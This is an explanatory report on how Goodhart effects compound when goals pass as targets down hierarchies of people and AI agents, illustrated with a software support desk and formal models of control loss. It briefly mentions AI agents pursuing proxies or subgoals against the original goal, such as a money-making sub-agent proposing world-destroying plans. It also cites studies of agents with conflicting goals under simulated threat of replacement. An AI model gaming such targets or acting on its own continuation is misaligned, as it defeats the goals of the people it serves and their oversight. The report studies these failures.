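# Compounding Goodhart effects in hierarchies of people and AI agents

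## How a goal turns into a chain of targets

In a Goodhart effect, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, the link between a measure and the goal behind it weakens once someone tries to raise the measure. The usual examples involve two parties, such as a school authority that rewards test scores and teachers who then drill their pupils for the test. Most large organizations have more levels. A board sets a numerical target for an executive, who derives a different one for a department head, who derives another for the staff. AI systems now hand work to one another in much the same way. The people or AI systems at each level work toward the target they were given. This report traces the original goal down through the levels and examines whether the damage compounds, that is, grows with the number of levels.

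The *goal* is what the person or body at the top of the hierarchy wants to bring about. A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that stands in for the goal. It becomes a *target* when a *principal* (the one who delegates) tells an *agent* (the one who carries out the task) to reach or improve it. Each handover of a target is a *hop*, and a series of hops is a *delegation chain*. An *intermediary* is an agent to the level above and a principal to the level below. *Divergence* is the gap between what a target rewards and what the goal requires.

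### The support desk

Suppose the owner of a subscription software company wants customers' problems solved. The owner cannot read every complaint, so they ask the director of customer service for fewer cancellations. This is a sensible proxy because customers with unsolved problems tend to leave, but it leaves out those who stay despite unsolved problems because switching would be a nuisance.

The director has little direct control over cancellations, which may come months after the problems that caused them, so the director asks the support desk manager to raise satisfaction scores on the short survey that follows each contact. Happier customers do cancel less, but the survey misses everyone who ignores it. It also records the customer's mood at the end of a conversation, so an agent who politely refuses to help can score higher than one who fixes the problem but is curt.

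The manager reads the low scores, finds many complaints about slow replies, and asks the workers to close every ticket (the record of one customer's request) within a day. The workers can meet that target even if their answers don't work, and they may never hear about cancellations.

Suppose a customer writes that the program loses invoices, and a proper diagnosis would take a developer three days. After twenty hours, the worker sends a link to a help page, closes the ticket and invites the customer to write again if the trouble persists. The customer does, and the worker closes the new ticket in the same way. The desk has now closed two tickets on time without solving the problem. If every worker treats every ticket like this, the desk fully meets its target, but the owner gets none of what the target was meant to achieve.

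The chain can fail even if nobody above the worker made a careless mistake. Each step relied on a correlation (problems with cancellations, cancellations with scores, scores with speed) that was probably real when someone looked at it. But if A correlates with B and B with C, A and C may still be uncorrelated, even when both correlations are 0.7. Using a correlation to steer people can also destroy it.

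### Goodhart's law and its relatives

Goodhart's own case was already a short chain of targets. In the early 1970s, central banks wanted to control inflation and chose the money supply as an intermediate variable they hoped to manage. Each bank picked the monetary aggregate with the steadiest past relationship to nominal incomes in its country. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down, and the breakdown seemed worst for the aggregates the banks had picked. At a conference in Sydney that year, Goodhart remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" when someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes". In *Goodhart's law* (2018), he called this a humorous, throwaway line based on limited observation and no deeper analysis.

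The shorter, popular form, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), an article about the spread of audit in British universities. Taken literally, it is too strong. In *Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails*, John, Caldwell and colleagues (2023) compared cases from neuroscience, economics and ecology and observed that the failure is often only partial. They argue that rewarding or selecting on an imperfect proxy creates pressure that tends to make it a worse approximation of the goal. This version is more useful for the support desk, because closing times may still carry some information after they become a target, and the manager needs to know how much.

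Two ideas related to Goodhart's law date from the same decade. The American psychologist Donald Campbell held that the more people use a quantitative social indicator for decisions, the more it will attract corruption and "distort and corrupt the social processes it is intended to monitor" (quoted in Manheim and Garrabrant's *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, 2018). The management scholar Steven Kerr assigned part of the blame to employers in the title of his 1975 article, *On the Folly of Rewarding A, While Hoping for B*.

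Goodhart also observed that authorities that have set a target often want to show that they met it, so they may hold back when they notice the people they regulate manipulating the result. This matters more in a chain than in a single pair. The manager who promised the director that a one-day rule would lift the scores is best placed to catch the manipulation, but can also gain from it. That manager has the same reason not to ask how the tickets close so fast.

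### Four mechanisms

"Goodhart's law" covers several different processes, and Manheim and Garrabrant separate four of them. Write G for the goal and M for the proxy.

*Regressional* effects come from noise. In the simplest model, M = G + error, with a normally distributed error, so selecting for a high M partly selects for a lucky error. Suppose the director ranks twenty teams by satisfaction score and copies the methods of the best. If true quality and error are both normal and vary equally, a team that scores ten points above the mean is probably about five points better than average, and the rest of its lead is luck. Copying its methods still helps, but less than its score suggests. Any inexact measure has this effect to some degree.

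How much it hurts depends on how the error is distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) analyses the same equation and finds only a weak effect for normally distributed errors. But when the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than that of the goal, enormous errors are more common than enormous successes, and among the top values of M, a higher M goes with a lower G. Errors that large are possible in a count with no upper limit, such as tickets closed per day, but not on a survey scale from one to five.

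*Extremal* effects appear when selection pushes the proxy outside the range in which anyone observed its link to the goal. Suppose the desk's records cover tickets that took between two and six days, and the quicker ones left happier customers. A one-day limit is outside that range. The manager may have wrongly assumed that the trend continues in a straight line, which Manheim and Garrabrant call model insufficiency. Or the relationship itself may change at some boundary, which is a change of regime. If a ticket is closed in less time than a diagnosis takes, the speed comes from skipping the diagnosis rather than from competence.

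In *causal* effects, the principal's own intervention breaks the link between the measure and the goal. If the owner moves all customers to annual contracts with a fee for leaving early, cancellations drop at once. They also stop tracking unsolved problems, since they did so only because unhappy customers were free to leave. This can happen even if nobody cheats and the owner understands the old relationship perfectly.

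*Adversarial* effects require another party with its own aims. Those aims may already exist, or the principal may create them by offering an incentive. Manheim and Garrabrant call the second kind cobra effects, after the (possibly legendary) story that British authorities in colonial India offered a reward for dead cobras and people began to breed them. Another example is a worker on a bonus for closed tickets who closes one unsolved and invites the customer to open another.

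These mechanisms often occur together, and all of them depend on *optimization pressure*, which is how hard an agent searches for a higher score and how many options it searches over. A tired worker with one stock reply exerts little pressure, while a system that tries ten thousand phrasings and keeps those after which customers stop writing exerts a great deal. This is why Manheim and Garrabrant thought the subject especially critical for AI.

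### Why people delegate by numbers anyway

Attention is scarce at the top of a hierarchy. If the desk handles 40,000 tickets a year and the owner spends five minutes on each, reading them all takes about 3,300 hours, well over a year of full-time work, while reading the cancellation count takes a moment. In *The New Science of Managing Agents*, Lattimer, Chong and colleagues (2026) draw on two old findings from research on human management. Workers have limited information and reasoning capacity, and passing information around an organization is necessary but takes resources. A number is about the easiest message to send, and the manager can send the same one to three workers or three hundred and compare the results.

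A number is also easy to check. People are less likely to argue about whether a case was "closed within a day" than about whether someone "solved the customer's problem". Economists study the underlying difficulty as the principal-agent problem, in which the agent knows and does things that the principal cannot see. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (Rauba, Cepenas and van der Schaar, 2026) illustrates it with a gold mine whose owner cannot observe whether the miner works hard. A good outcome is worth $2,000 and a bad one $500. Hard work yields the good outcome two times in three, and slack work one time in three. With a fixed wage, the miner slacks and the employer expects $1,000. With a $100 bonus for the good outcome, the miner works hard and the employer's expected profit rises to about $1,433.

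So paying for results can work very well, but this example is favourable in one respect, because the employer pays for the thing it wants, gold. At the support desk, the company pays for something that only tends to accompany what the owner wants. When the principal can measure only some aspects of the work, a different theory of incentives is needed, which belongs with the choice of rewards.

### What can go wrong at a single hop

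When a hop fails, it matters which of three things happened, because the repairs differ.

The message may have been garbled. The manager set a sound target, closure within a day *where possible*, but the night shift received it without the qualifier, as a strict limit. Asking the workers to explain in their own words what they are supposed to do would reveal the error, and a clearer instruction would fix it. This is not a Goodhart effect, because it happens before anyone starts optimizing for the target.

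Alternatively, the proxy may have been a bad choice. The workers understand the one-day limit exactly as the manager meant it and pursue it in good faith, but customers still lose their invoices. A simple test is to imagine an honest worker who fully meets the target and ask whether this also achieves the goal. If it doesn't, clearer wording won't help, and stricter enforcement will only push workers harder toward the wrong target. Regressional, extremal and causal effects can all arise this way, even when staff are perfectly loyal.

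The remaining possibility is *gaming*, in which the agent raises the score by means that do not serve the goal. The clearest sign of gaming is that the agent had a better option. A worker is gaming if they could have fixed the fault by the afternoon but sent the help-page link because it was quicker. If they had no chance of fixing it within the limit, the main problem is a bad target. Judging by the available options also means the observer does not have to guess at motives, which is hard with people and harder with software.

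Rauba and colleagues distinguish unequal information from conflicting goals, and hold that unequal information is harmless by itself so long as agents report truthfully and their incentives fully match the principal's. This offers little reassurance in a chain, because a loyal worker who has never heard of the owner's goal will keep closing the invoice ticket and truthfully report that it is closed. Much of their evidence for conflicting goals in AI agents comes from simulated settings, some of which put a model under threat of replacement. But the support desk is likely to fail even if no subordinate is scheming.

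### When the intermediary is an AI agent

An AI agent here means a language model equipped with tools and set to work on a task. Such agents now routinely direct other agents. In *Orchestrating a One-Person Software Factory*, Groth (2026), a developer of Mac apps, describes using one "orchestrator" agent per project. It builds nothing itself, but creates other agents, delegates the work to them and serves as Groth's main contact. Groth soon had orchestrators for marketing and customer support too. To keep track, Groth had a coloured mark put in the title of every thread of work: green if it was ready for a decision, yellow if it needed input and red if it was stuck. The marks were a proxy for progress, adopted for the same reason as the owner's cancellation count, and Groth has since dropped them. Commercial tools offer similar arrangements. *Claude Code Swarms* (2026) reports that *Claude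 Code*, Anthropic's programming tool, lets a lead agent delegate to several teammates at once. In *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (2026) describe a team of 1,000 agents working on a mathematical proof.

A *brief* is the text one agent uses to hand a task to another. If the delegating agent leaves out something it knows, the receiving agent must discover it or do without. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) gives an extreme case, in which an agent that wants to save the world needs money and creates a sub-agent that only tries to make money. The sub-agent may then propose plans that destroy the world to make more money, because it was given the subgoal correctly but not the reason for it.

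Divergence may grow with depth. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) raises the possibility that harmless quirks in individual agents compound into bad results for the whole system. But a hop can also remove error, and formal models of how losses accumulate show what determines whether error grows or shrinks.

Human organizations have long experience with targets, and some of what they have learned may carry over to AI agents. Lattimer and colleagues borrowed ideas from human management to organize agents running OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol, and the success rate on a set of hard mathematical problems rose from 35 to 78 percent with the model unchanged. They still do not expect every finding to transfer. People have careers and bonuses, so their motives differ from those of agents. An overseer can also rewind an agent and run it again, which is impossible with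 a person.

A capable intermediary might be able to undo the damage by *re-anchoring*, which means adjusting its target to fit the original goal. A manager who knew what the owner wanted could exempt hard tickets from the one-day rule, and an AI intermediary could do the same if its brief included the goal. But Lattimer and colleagues note two weaknesses in present agents that could make this harder. Agents tend to agree with what they are told even when it is wrong, and those built on the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so a second agent may not catch the first one's error.

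## Estimating how much of the goal survives the chain

Suppose the software company grows and puts team leaders between the support desk manager and the workers, so that the chain from the owner has four hops instead of three. Whether the extra hop means that less of the owner's goal survives depends largely on what people do with the faults in the targets they receive, and the main models of delegation disagree on this.

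### A fixed share lost at every hop

Williamson (1967), in *Hierarchical Control and Optimum Firm Size*, attributed limits on firm size to the layers of management between the top and the shop floor, each of which passes on instructions and information imperfectly. He drew on experiments by the psychologist Frederic Bartlett, in which people reproduced a story or drawing in turn, each from the previous person's version. After eighteen people, a drawing of an owl had become a recognizable cat. Bartlett noticed that people could be content with their copies and believe they had left out only minor details.

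Williamson wrote *a* for the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively satisfies. If *a* is the same at every hop, a² of the original intentions survive two hops and aⁿ survive n. (Williamson counted levels instead of hops, so his exponent is one less than the number of levels.) *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) gives a worked example. If 90 percent of the top manager's instructions reach the next manager intact, and 95 percent of those reach the worker intact, the worker receives 85.5 percent of the original instructions intact (0.90 × 0.95). If *a* were 0.9 at every hop, the support desk would satisfy 73 percent of the owner's intentions after three hops and 66 percent after four.

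*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) applies the same formula to AI agents that delegate to one another. If each hop loses 3 percent of the original intent, five hops lose 1 − 0.97⁵, or 14.1 percent, and ten lose 26.3 percent. The 3 percent is an assumption, chosen to show how the loss grows with the number of hops. At 10 percent per hop, five hops lose 41 percent, so the formula is of little use without a measurement of the loss at a single hop.

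The same arithmetic limits the size of a firm. If every manager has *s* subordinates, adding a level multiplies the number of workers, and roughly the wage bill, by *s*, but multiplies useful output by only *a* × *s*. In an invented example, each manager has ten subordinates, *a* = 0.9, pay rises by half with each level up, and each worker's output would be worth twice their wage if *a* were 1. With four hops and 10,000 workers, the firm's profit equals about 1,360 workers' wages. With five hops and 100,000 workers, it falls to about 450, and with six hops the firm loses money. Williamson showed that there is a most profitable number of levels whenever *a* is below 1, and that this number rises with *a*.

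In practice, *a* is hard to estimate. If workers close every ticket on time but solve half the problems, they meet 100 percent of their targets. But Williamson's *a* refers to what the manager actually wanted, which may be much more than closing tickets on time, so using the share of targets met as *a* will overestimate it. Williamson expected some loss even among people with identical objectives, and more among people whose objectives differ. In later models, *a* depends on how closely managers supervise and whether they collude with their staff, and therefore also on how people are rewarded.

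Because the losses multiply, one bad hop can ruin an otherwise good chain. Four hops at 0.95 and one at 0.5 leave 41 percent of the goal, and perfecting the four good hops would raise this only to 50 percent. *Reducing Control Loss in Organizations*, which simulated Williamson's model for three to eleven levels, similarly advises that control be uniformly high throughout an organization whose units depend on one another's work. The simulations also favoured mentoring in large organizations with low turnover, and dual hierarchies, which add a second line of authority beside the first, in small organizations or those with high turnover.

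### Depth against span

An organization needs fewer hops if each manager has a larger *span of control*, which is the number of people the manager directly supervises. With 1,000 workers and a span of 10, one person directs ten, who direct a hundred, who direct the workers, for a total of three hops and 111 managers. With a span of 4, the same workforce needs five hops and 334 managers. If *a* is 0.9 in both cases, 73 percent of the top's intentions survive with a span of 10 and 59 percent with a span of 4.

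But *a* is unlikely to be the same in both hierarchies. A manager with four subordinates has more time for each than a manager with ten, so van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn expect control at each level to improve as the span shrinks. The narrow hierarchy preserves as much of the goal as the wide one if *a* rises from 0.9 to about 0.94, so that each hop loses about 6 percent instead of 10. Apart from rounding, this threshold doesn't depend on the size of the workforce, because a larger workforce lengthens both chains in the same proportion. The support desk's new team leaders would help preserve more of the goal only if closer supervision cut the average loss per hop from 10 percent to below 7.6 percent.

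*Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (He, 2026) identifies conditions under which a narrower span can never make up for the added depth in a tree of AI agents. The paper models findings moving up to a root agent rather than targets moving down, but the trade-off is much the same. An agent that receives b items keeps each with probability C × b^(−δ), where C is the chance that an item on its own survives one summary and δ measures how much crowding hurts. If N findings pass through k levels of equal span, each agent handles only N^(1/k) items, but the crowding penalty applies k times. The k penalties multiply to N^(−δ), whatever k is. Only the factor C^k depends on depth, and since C can't exceed 1, a flat arrangement delivers the most findings.

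This depends on the power law. If agents can summarize up to, say, eight items with almost no loss, several levels with a span of eight may work as well as one level or better. He also gives a reason to accept some loss. The root agent keeps its context (the text it works from) for the whole task, so any error that enters it stays there. With three levels, the root reads ten summaries instead of all 1,000 findings and has far fewer chances to pick up a lasting error. He weighs this protection against measured losses of roughly 45 percent of the findings per added level and concludes that two or three levels are best.

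*Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) presents the right span of control for AI agents in general as an open design question. The question covers both agents that direct other agents and the human experts who oversee them. For the experts, the span has to account for fatigue and keep their error rate acceptable.

### Whether inherited errors fade or grow

Williamson assumed that losses only accumulate and that nobody further down makes up for them. In 1980, the economists Robin Marris and Dennis Mueller instead modeled the message at each level as b times the message from above, plus a new error. They thought that effective monitoring could bring b below 1, and concluded that an organization could grow indefinitely without losing efficiency. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject this, arguing that a copy would then be more faithful than its original, and "No amount of monitoring can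 ever achieve that."

The objection holds if the manager knows only what the director's request says, because the manager then can't recover what the director left out. But managers usually know more than their instructions. In this case, the manager can read the complaints and see that customers are losing invoices, even if the director talks only about satisfaction scores.

A small model shows how much depends on this. It is an illustration with invented numbers. Let the goal have a variance of 1, and let the target after k hops equal the goal plus an error with variance vₖ. Each intermediary passes down a share λ of the error in the target it received (the *carry-over factor*) and adds a new, independent error with variance σ². The variance of a scaled error changes with the square of the scale, so

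vₖ = λ²vₖ₋₁ + σ², with v₀ = 0.

If the errors are independent of the goal, the correlation between target and goal is 1/√(1 + vₖ). El-Mhamdi and Hoang, in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, use the same formula for a single proxy. With σ² = 0.25, the correlations are:

| Hops | λ = 0.5 | λ = 1 | λ = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
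| 5 | 0.87 | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.30 |

The three chains are indistinguishable after one hop. When intermediaries halve the error they inherit (λ = 0.5), the correlation levels off near 0.87 and further hops barely lower it. When they pass the error on unchanged, the correlation keeps falling, but more slowly with each hop. When they enlarge the error by a fifth (λ = 1.2), the target is only weakly correlated with the goal by the eighth hop. So delegation doesn't always compound error. A long chain with λ = 0.5 preserves more of the goal than a short one with λ = 1.2, and someone who knows only the number of hops can't tell which kind they have.

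Rearranging the model gives a new target equal to λ times the old target, plus (1 − λ) times the goal, plus the new error. With λ = 0.5, for example, the goal itself gets half the weight. To keep λ below 1, an intermediary therefore has to learn about the goal from some source other than the old target. The copying argument leaves out this condition. Telling intermediaries the goal is one way to meet it, but every way requires information about the goal that bypasses the chain.

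When λ is above 1, the weight on the goal is negative, which can happen naturally. Suppose the director will replace the manager if satisfaction scores don't rise by spring. The manager compares ten policies and picks the one that raises scores most. That policy is likely to exploit what the survey misses, for example by asking for a rating before the customer has tried the fix. The survey was already a slightly faulty proxy, and choosing a policy by its score made it worse.

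Even in the middle column, the correlation falls more slowly than under Williamson's formula. If it shrank by the same proportion at every hop, starting from the 0.89 in the table, it would drop to 0.1 after about 21 hops. With λ = 1 and a new error of constant size at each hop, it takes 396 hops. A proportional loss means that each new error grows with the variation already in the target, whereas an error of constant size matters less as that variation accumulates. The better model probably varies from chain to chain. A vague instruction that each level reinterprets from scratch seems closer to a proportional loss, and a rounding error in a report seems closer to a constant error.

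The carry-over factor also affects where a repair does the most good. In a chain of three hops with λ = 0.5, the variance added at the first hop shrinks to a sixteenth by the end, while the variance added at the last hop counts in full, so the owner should look first at the instructions the workers receive. With λ = 1.2 and eight hops, the variance from the first hop grows almost thirteenfold by the end, so the choice of the first target matters most.

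In principle, λ can be estimated from data. Suppose someone phones customers to find out whether their problems were solved, then correlates the answers, team by team, with the measure used at each level. Each correlation r gives an error variance v = 1/r² − 1, and if σ² is the same at every hop, λ² equals (v₃ − v₂)/(v₂ − v₁). Correlations of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.72 give a λ of about 1.06, so the chain magnifies errors slightly. If the last correlation is 0.75 instead, λ is 0.81 and the chain reduces them. That difference of 0.03 in the correlation is well within sampling error for a few dozen teams. With only three hops, it is safer to report the correlations themselves than to extrapolate from them to a deeper hierarchy.

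Errors can also compound over time. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn simulated a boss who gives orders to an honest, obedient worker and relies partly on the worker's reports to decide what to order and ask next. Slightly wrong information leads to slightly wrong questions, which bring back worse information. Control collapsed suddenly and permanently within 100 rounds of decisions in eight of ten runs, and in the other two when they ran longer. They conclude that every organization eventually becomes uncontrollable. But in an earlier version, where the quality of the answers was proportional to the quality of the questions, control fluctuated without collapsing. They thought proportionality was unrealistic and added an exponent of 1.2, citing experiments in which people distorted material more when it made less sense to them. The collapse therefore depends on an exponent that nobody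 has measured in an organization.

### When one bad link dominates

The correlations in the table describe all the options an agent might choose from. But an agent under pressure chooses from the top of the ranking, where the shape of the error distribution can matter more than its variance. This is why power-law errors, which are occasionally enormous, are much worse than normally distributed ones.

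Suppose two workers each close more than 100 tickets a day, but one solves 60 problems a day and the other solves 10. To pass 100, the first needs an error of more than 40 in the count and the second needs one of more than 90. When errors follow a power law, those above a given threshold exceed it on average by an amount proportional to the threshold. If that amount is half the threshold, the first worker averages 120 closures and the second 145. Among workers who pass 100, those who solve fewer problems therefore tend to have the highest counts. El-Mhamdi and Hoang use this mechanism to explain why the correlation turns negative at the top.

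They also estimated how selective one can safely be when the goal has an upper limit and the error follows a power law. If the overall correlation between proxy and goal is 0.9, selecting more strictly than roughly the top half may be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.99, the threshold is the top 14 percent. Many managers select the top 1 percent of something, but doing so safely requires a correlation of about 0.99995, and few have a measure that good.

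If the goal also follows a power law and has a thicker tail than the error, the correlation among the very best options approaches 1, so hard selection is safe. If the error's tail is thicker, the correlation turns negative, but perhaps only under very hard selection. In one of the paper's examples, the reversal appears only when someone selects about one option in four million. A pilot with a few thousand options would not have revealed it, which is a reason for caution when a company moves a target from people to software that can search far more widely.

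In a simulation by El-Mhamdi and Hoang, an algorithm recommends content to a user whose tastes shift toward whatever they have already consumed. The proxy underestimated this shift but still had a correlation of 0.8 with the goal. Of 100,000 random settings of the algorithm, the one with the highest proxy score scored 986 on the goal, while the highest goal score among them was 56,539.

Most of these results assume that the error is independent of the goal. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*, an essay on the same problem, states that under this assumption, choosing by the proxy does no worse on average than choosing at random. "Harmful" here means that stronger selection loses what milder selection had gained. The essay acknowledges that independence fails in practice, for instance because elaborate plans tend to have larger effects and to be harder to judge.

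*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption. When goal and error are jointly normal and the goal varies more than the error, the correlation at the top still fades to zero, but the expected value of the goal keeps rising. The paper calls this the benign case. If the goal has variance 1, the error has variance 0.25, and the two are uncorrelated, about 80 percent of each additional point on the target is real progress. The paper also constructs a case in which the error has a heavy tail and its largest values go with the smallest values of the goal. Stronger selection then drives the goal to its minimum, which is worse than choosing at random. This is only one constructed example, but the pattern is easy to imagine at the support desk, where a worker who closes tickets without reading them has both the largest error and the fewest solved problems.

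The errors from each link in a chain add up, so one link with heavy-tailed error can determine what happens at the top of the ranking. *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* explains why using a sum of two components. If both are normal, extreme values are so rare that a very high total most likely comes from a moderately high value of each. If one has a much heavier tail, a very high total most likely comes from an enormous value of that one and an ordinary value of the other. An error more than five standard deviations above the mean occurs about once in 3.5 million draws if errors are normal, but about once in 200 if the probability of exceeding x is 1/x³.

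At the support desk, the weak link is the count of closed tickets, the only one of the three measures without an upper limit. A script that closes every ticket at midnight will top any ranking, and better surveys would not change this. A corrective intermediary would help only partly, because halving a power-law error makes errors above a given size rarer (by a factor of eight in the 1/x³ case), but the tail still falls off just as slowly. Capping the number of closures that count toward the target would help more, because extreme counts could then no longer determine who ranks first.

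### Evidence from working organizations

*The transmission of control through organizational hierarchy* (Ouchi, 1978) is the most direct test of how control passes down a hierarchy. Ouchi combined 2,363 questionnaires into data on 215 departments and distinguished *behavior control*, in which managers watch how people work, from *output control*, in which they measure what people produce. Output control passed through three levels of hierarchy with relatively little loss, but behavior control showed almost no consistency from one level to the next, apparently because it depends on local conditions, such as whether a manager sits close enough to the workers to watch them.

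The finding on output control seems at first to count against Williamson, since *a* appears to be close to 1. It also contrasts with Bartlett's experiments, in which names and numbers rarely survived more than a few retellings. Bartlett's participants passed on stories from memory, whereas a company can write a sales figure down and check it at every level.

The more important difference is between how faithfully a measure is passed down and how relevant it is. Ouchi's result concerns how consistently control by output carries from level to level, but it doesn't show whether the outputs reflected what the top wanted. A target of "95 percent of tickets closed within a day" can pass unchanged from manager to team leader to worker, even though it doesn't measure whether the problems were solved. In the recursion, a perfectly copied number has λ = 1 and no new error, so its initial divergence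 from the goal reaches the bottom unchanged. Because numbers are so easy to pass on, they may even make matters worse, since everyone in the chain can truthfully report that they passed on exactly what they received.

Evidence from whole firms is more indirect. *Strategy and Structure in Interaction*, by Canbäck, Samouel and Price, tested Williamson's ideas on 784 large American manufacturers and found that distorted communication, among other drawbacks of size, was associated with weaker performance. It also reports that no American business has more than ten levels. Both findings fit a model in which adding levels hurts performance. But the data came from sources such as organization charts, company filings and executives' biographies, at a single point in time. The study didn't track how instructions changed as they passed down through a firm, so it can't distinguish a proportional loss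 from errors that add up. Firms may also have other reasons to stop at ten levels.

Some forces also limit divergence, and John and colleagues describe how these might work in nested systems. In their example, a company wants profit and judges its sales department by revenue. The department adopts revenue as its own goal and judges its staff by the number of calls they make. The staff keep calls short to fit more in, although longer calls would sell more. The proxy at each level becomes the goal of the next, as at the support desk. But the company also has to survive in a market. If short calls cost it enough revenue, it will go bankrupt, so its management has a reason to make sure the department's revenue figures are accurate, and the department then has a reason to care whether calls lead to sales. John and colleagues call this downward chain of constraints a *proxy cascade*.

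They attribute the pressure toward divergence to two conditions: the proxy has consequences for the agents, and the agents can raise it in ways that do not serve the goal equally well. These conditions do not make failure certain. Some proxies have such a direct causal link to the goal that nobody can fake them, and others stay informative even when everyone inflates them. Sometimes the people in charge can tolerate some noise.

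The proxy cascade argument relies on a hypothetical company and has no data on how quickly or how often such corrections arrive. The cascade also protects only what the market rewards. Customers who stay despite unsolved problems keep paying, so the software company has little financial reason to correct a target that neglects them. In the recursion, bankruptcy caps the total error, but λ may stay above 1 at every hop until the company goes bankrupt, which can take years. Public authorities rarely go bankrupt, and John and colleagues expect proxy failure to be most persistent and far-reaching where those who set the targets face few constraints themselves.

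## Choosing what to reward at each level

After choosing a target, a principal has to decide how much pay, praise or promotion should depend on it. When the target is a proxy, as it is at every level of the support desk, it may be best to reward it weakly or not at all.

### When the best bonus is zero

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies an agent who divides attention among several tasks, only some of which the principal can measure. Suppose a worker can spend each hour either closing tickets quickly, which the company counts, or diagnosing faults, which it can't observe. The worker likes the job enough to work eight hours without a bonus and will divide them however the manager asks. Beyond eight hours the work becomes a strain, which depends only on the total hours worked.

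A worker on a fixed salary will spend four hours on diagnosis and four on closing tickets if the manager asks. If the company adds a small bonus for closed tickets, the worker moves every hour to closing them, because diagnosis is just as tiring but earns nothing extra. If quick replies are worthless without any diagnosis, the company then pays the bonus and gets nothing of value. The best bonus is therefore zero, even if the worker doesn't mind risk and the company counts closures without error.

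The result is this stark because the worker can move hours freely from one task to the other. In the general case a bonus draws away only some of the unmeasured work. The worker adds hours to the measured task until the strain of the last one equals the bonus, and the company wants them to stop where that strain equals the net gain. Leaving out a correction for risk, Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula therefore comes to

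best bonus = B₁ − B₂ × d,

where B₁ is the value of another hour on the measured task, B₂ the value of another hour on the unmeasured one, and d the number of unmeasured hours that each additional measured hour displaces. Say an hour of quick replies is worth $20 to the company and an hour of diagnosis $50. If d is 0.2, the best bonus is $10 an hour. At 0.4 it is zero, and above that the company should discourage quick replies. If one task makes the other easier, d is negative and the bonus should exceed $20. When the count is noisy and the worker dislikes risk, the best bonus moves closer to zero.

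Some pay practices fit this account. Electronics firms tended to employ their own salespeople where they found individual sales hard to measure, and to use independent representatives otherwise. Fast-food franchisees kept at least 90 percent of their sales, while managers of near-identical company-owned outlets typically had no explicit incentives. Holmstrom and Milgrom argue that franchisees also own the long-term value of the outlet, so they have a reason to maintain it. Strong rewards can work well in narrow jobs. Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, cites a car windshield installer whose output rose after it switched from salaries to piece rates, but adds that few jobs are so easy to monitor.

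The shape of the reward matters too. Under a threshold such as a one-day limit, a worker has no further reason to hurry with a ticket once it has passed 24 hours. Gibbons describes division managers at Heinz, who received a bonus only if earnings rose from the previous year. They delivered steady growth by shifting the timing of shipments and prepaying for services, at some cost to the firm. A reward proportional to performance removes the threshold, but it still encourages the wrong thing if the measure is wrong.

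Before attaching a bonus to closing times, the manager should find out what work the employees would do less of and how valuable that work is. If they would do less valuable diagnosis, Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest changing the jobs. One group could handle password resets and billing questions on a strong bonus, while another diagnoses faults on a salary. The manager could also restrict the competing task, for instance by setting aside hours when nobody takes new tickets.

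Hiring can also reduce the problem. Chaigneau (2026), in *Misaligned Agents*, argues that a firm should choose managers who personally favor whatever it measures badly, because it can then strongly reward what it measures well without causing them to neglect the rest. *The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers* (2026) reaches the same conclusion for companies that pursue both profit and social impact. For example, a team leader who hates leaving a fault undiagnosed could safely receive a larger bonus for speed than one who doesn't care. Both papers are theoretical, and a company would have to recognize this trait in an interview, where every candidate has a reason to claim it.

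### The angle between goal and measure

*Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, 2002) describes a performance measure by its distortion and its risk. Gibbons sets out a simple version in which distortion has a geometric meaning. A worker chooses amounts a₁ and a₂ of two activities. The contribution to the goal is f₁a₁ + f₂a₂ and the measured score is g₁a₁ + g₂a₂, each with some random noise. The effort costs the worker ½a₁² + ½a₂², and the company pays a bonus of b per point. The goal and the measure can then be drawn as two arrows, f = (f₁, f₂) and g = (g₁, g₂), with an angle θ between them.

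The worker does best by choosing a₁ = bg₁ and a₂ = bg₂, so the effort always points in the direction of the measure, and the bonus determines only how much of it there is. The surplus, meaning the contribution to the goal minus the cost of the effort, is

b(f₁g₁ + f₂g₂) − ½b²(g₁² + g₂²).

The surplus is largest when b = (|f|/|g|) cos θ, where |f| and |g| are the lengths of the arrows. It is then ½|f|²cos²θ. If the company could reward the goal itself, the surplus would be ½|f|², so the best bonus on an imperfect measure produces a fraction cos²θ of the ideal surplus. A bonus twice as large as the best one produces no surplus, and a larger one makes the surplus negative.

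For example, suppose a unit of diagnosis solves three problems and raises the survey score by one point, while a unit of quick replies solves one problem and raises the score by three. The cosine of the angle is (3×1 + 1×3)/10 = 0.6, so θ is about 53° and the company gets 36 percent of the ideal surplus. Quick replies don't take time from diagnosis in this model, since each activity has a separate cost. If they competed, as in the previous model, the loss could be greater.

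A measure can correlate strongly with the goal even when the angle between them is large. Gibbons compares a firm's accounting earnings with its stock price. Both rise and fall with the business cycle, so they may correlate strongly, yet a manager paid on earnings will neglect long-run investments that only the stock price reflects. Similarly, a server outage raises cancellations and lowers satisfaction scores in the same month, whatever the workers do. Shared shocks can also distort correlations across teams, which makes those correlations a less reliable way to estimate divergence.

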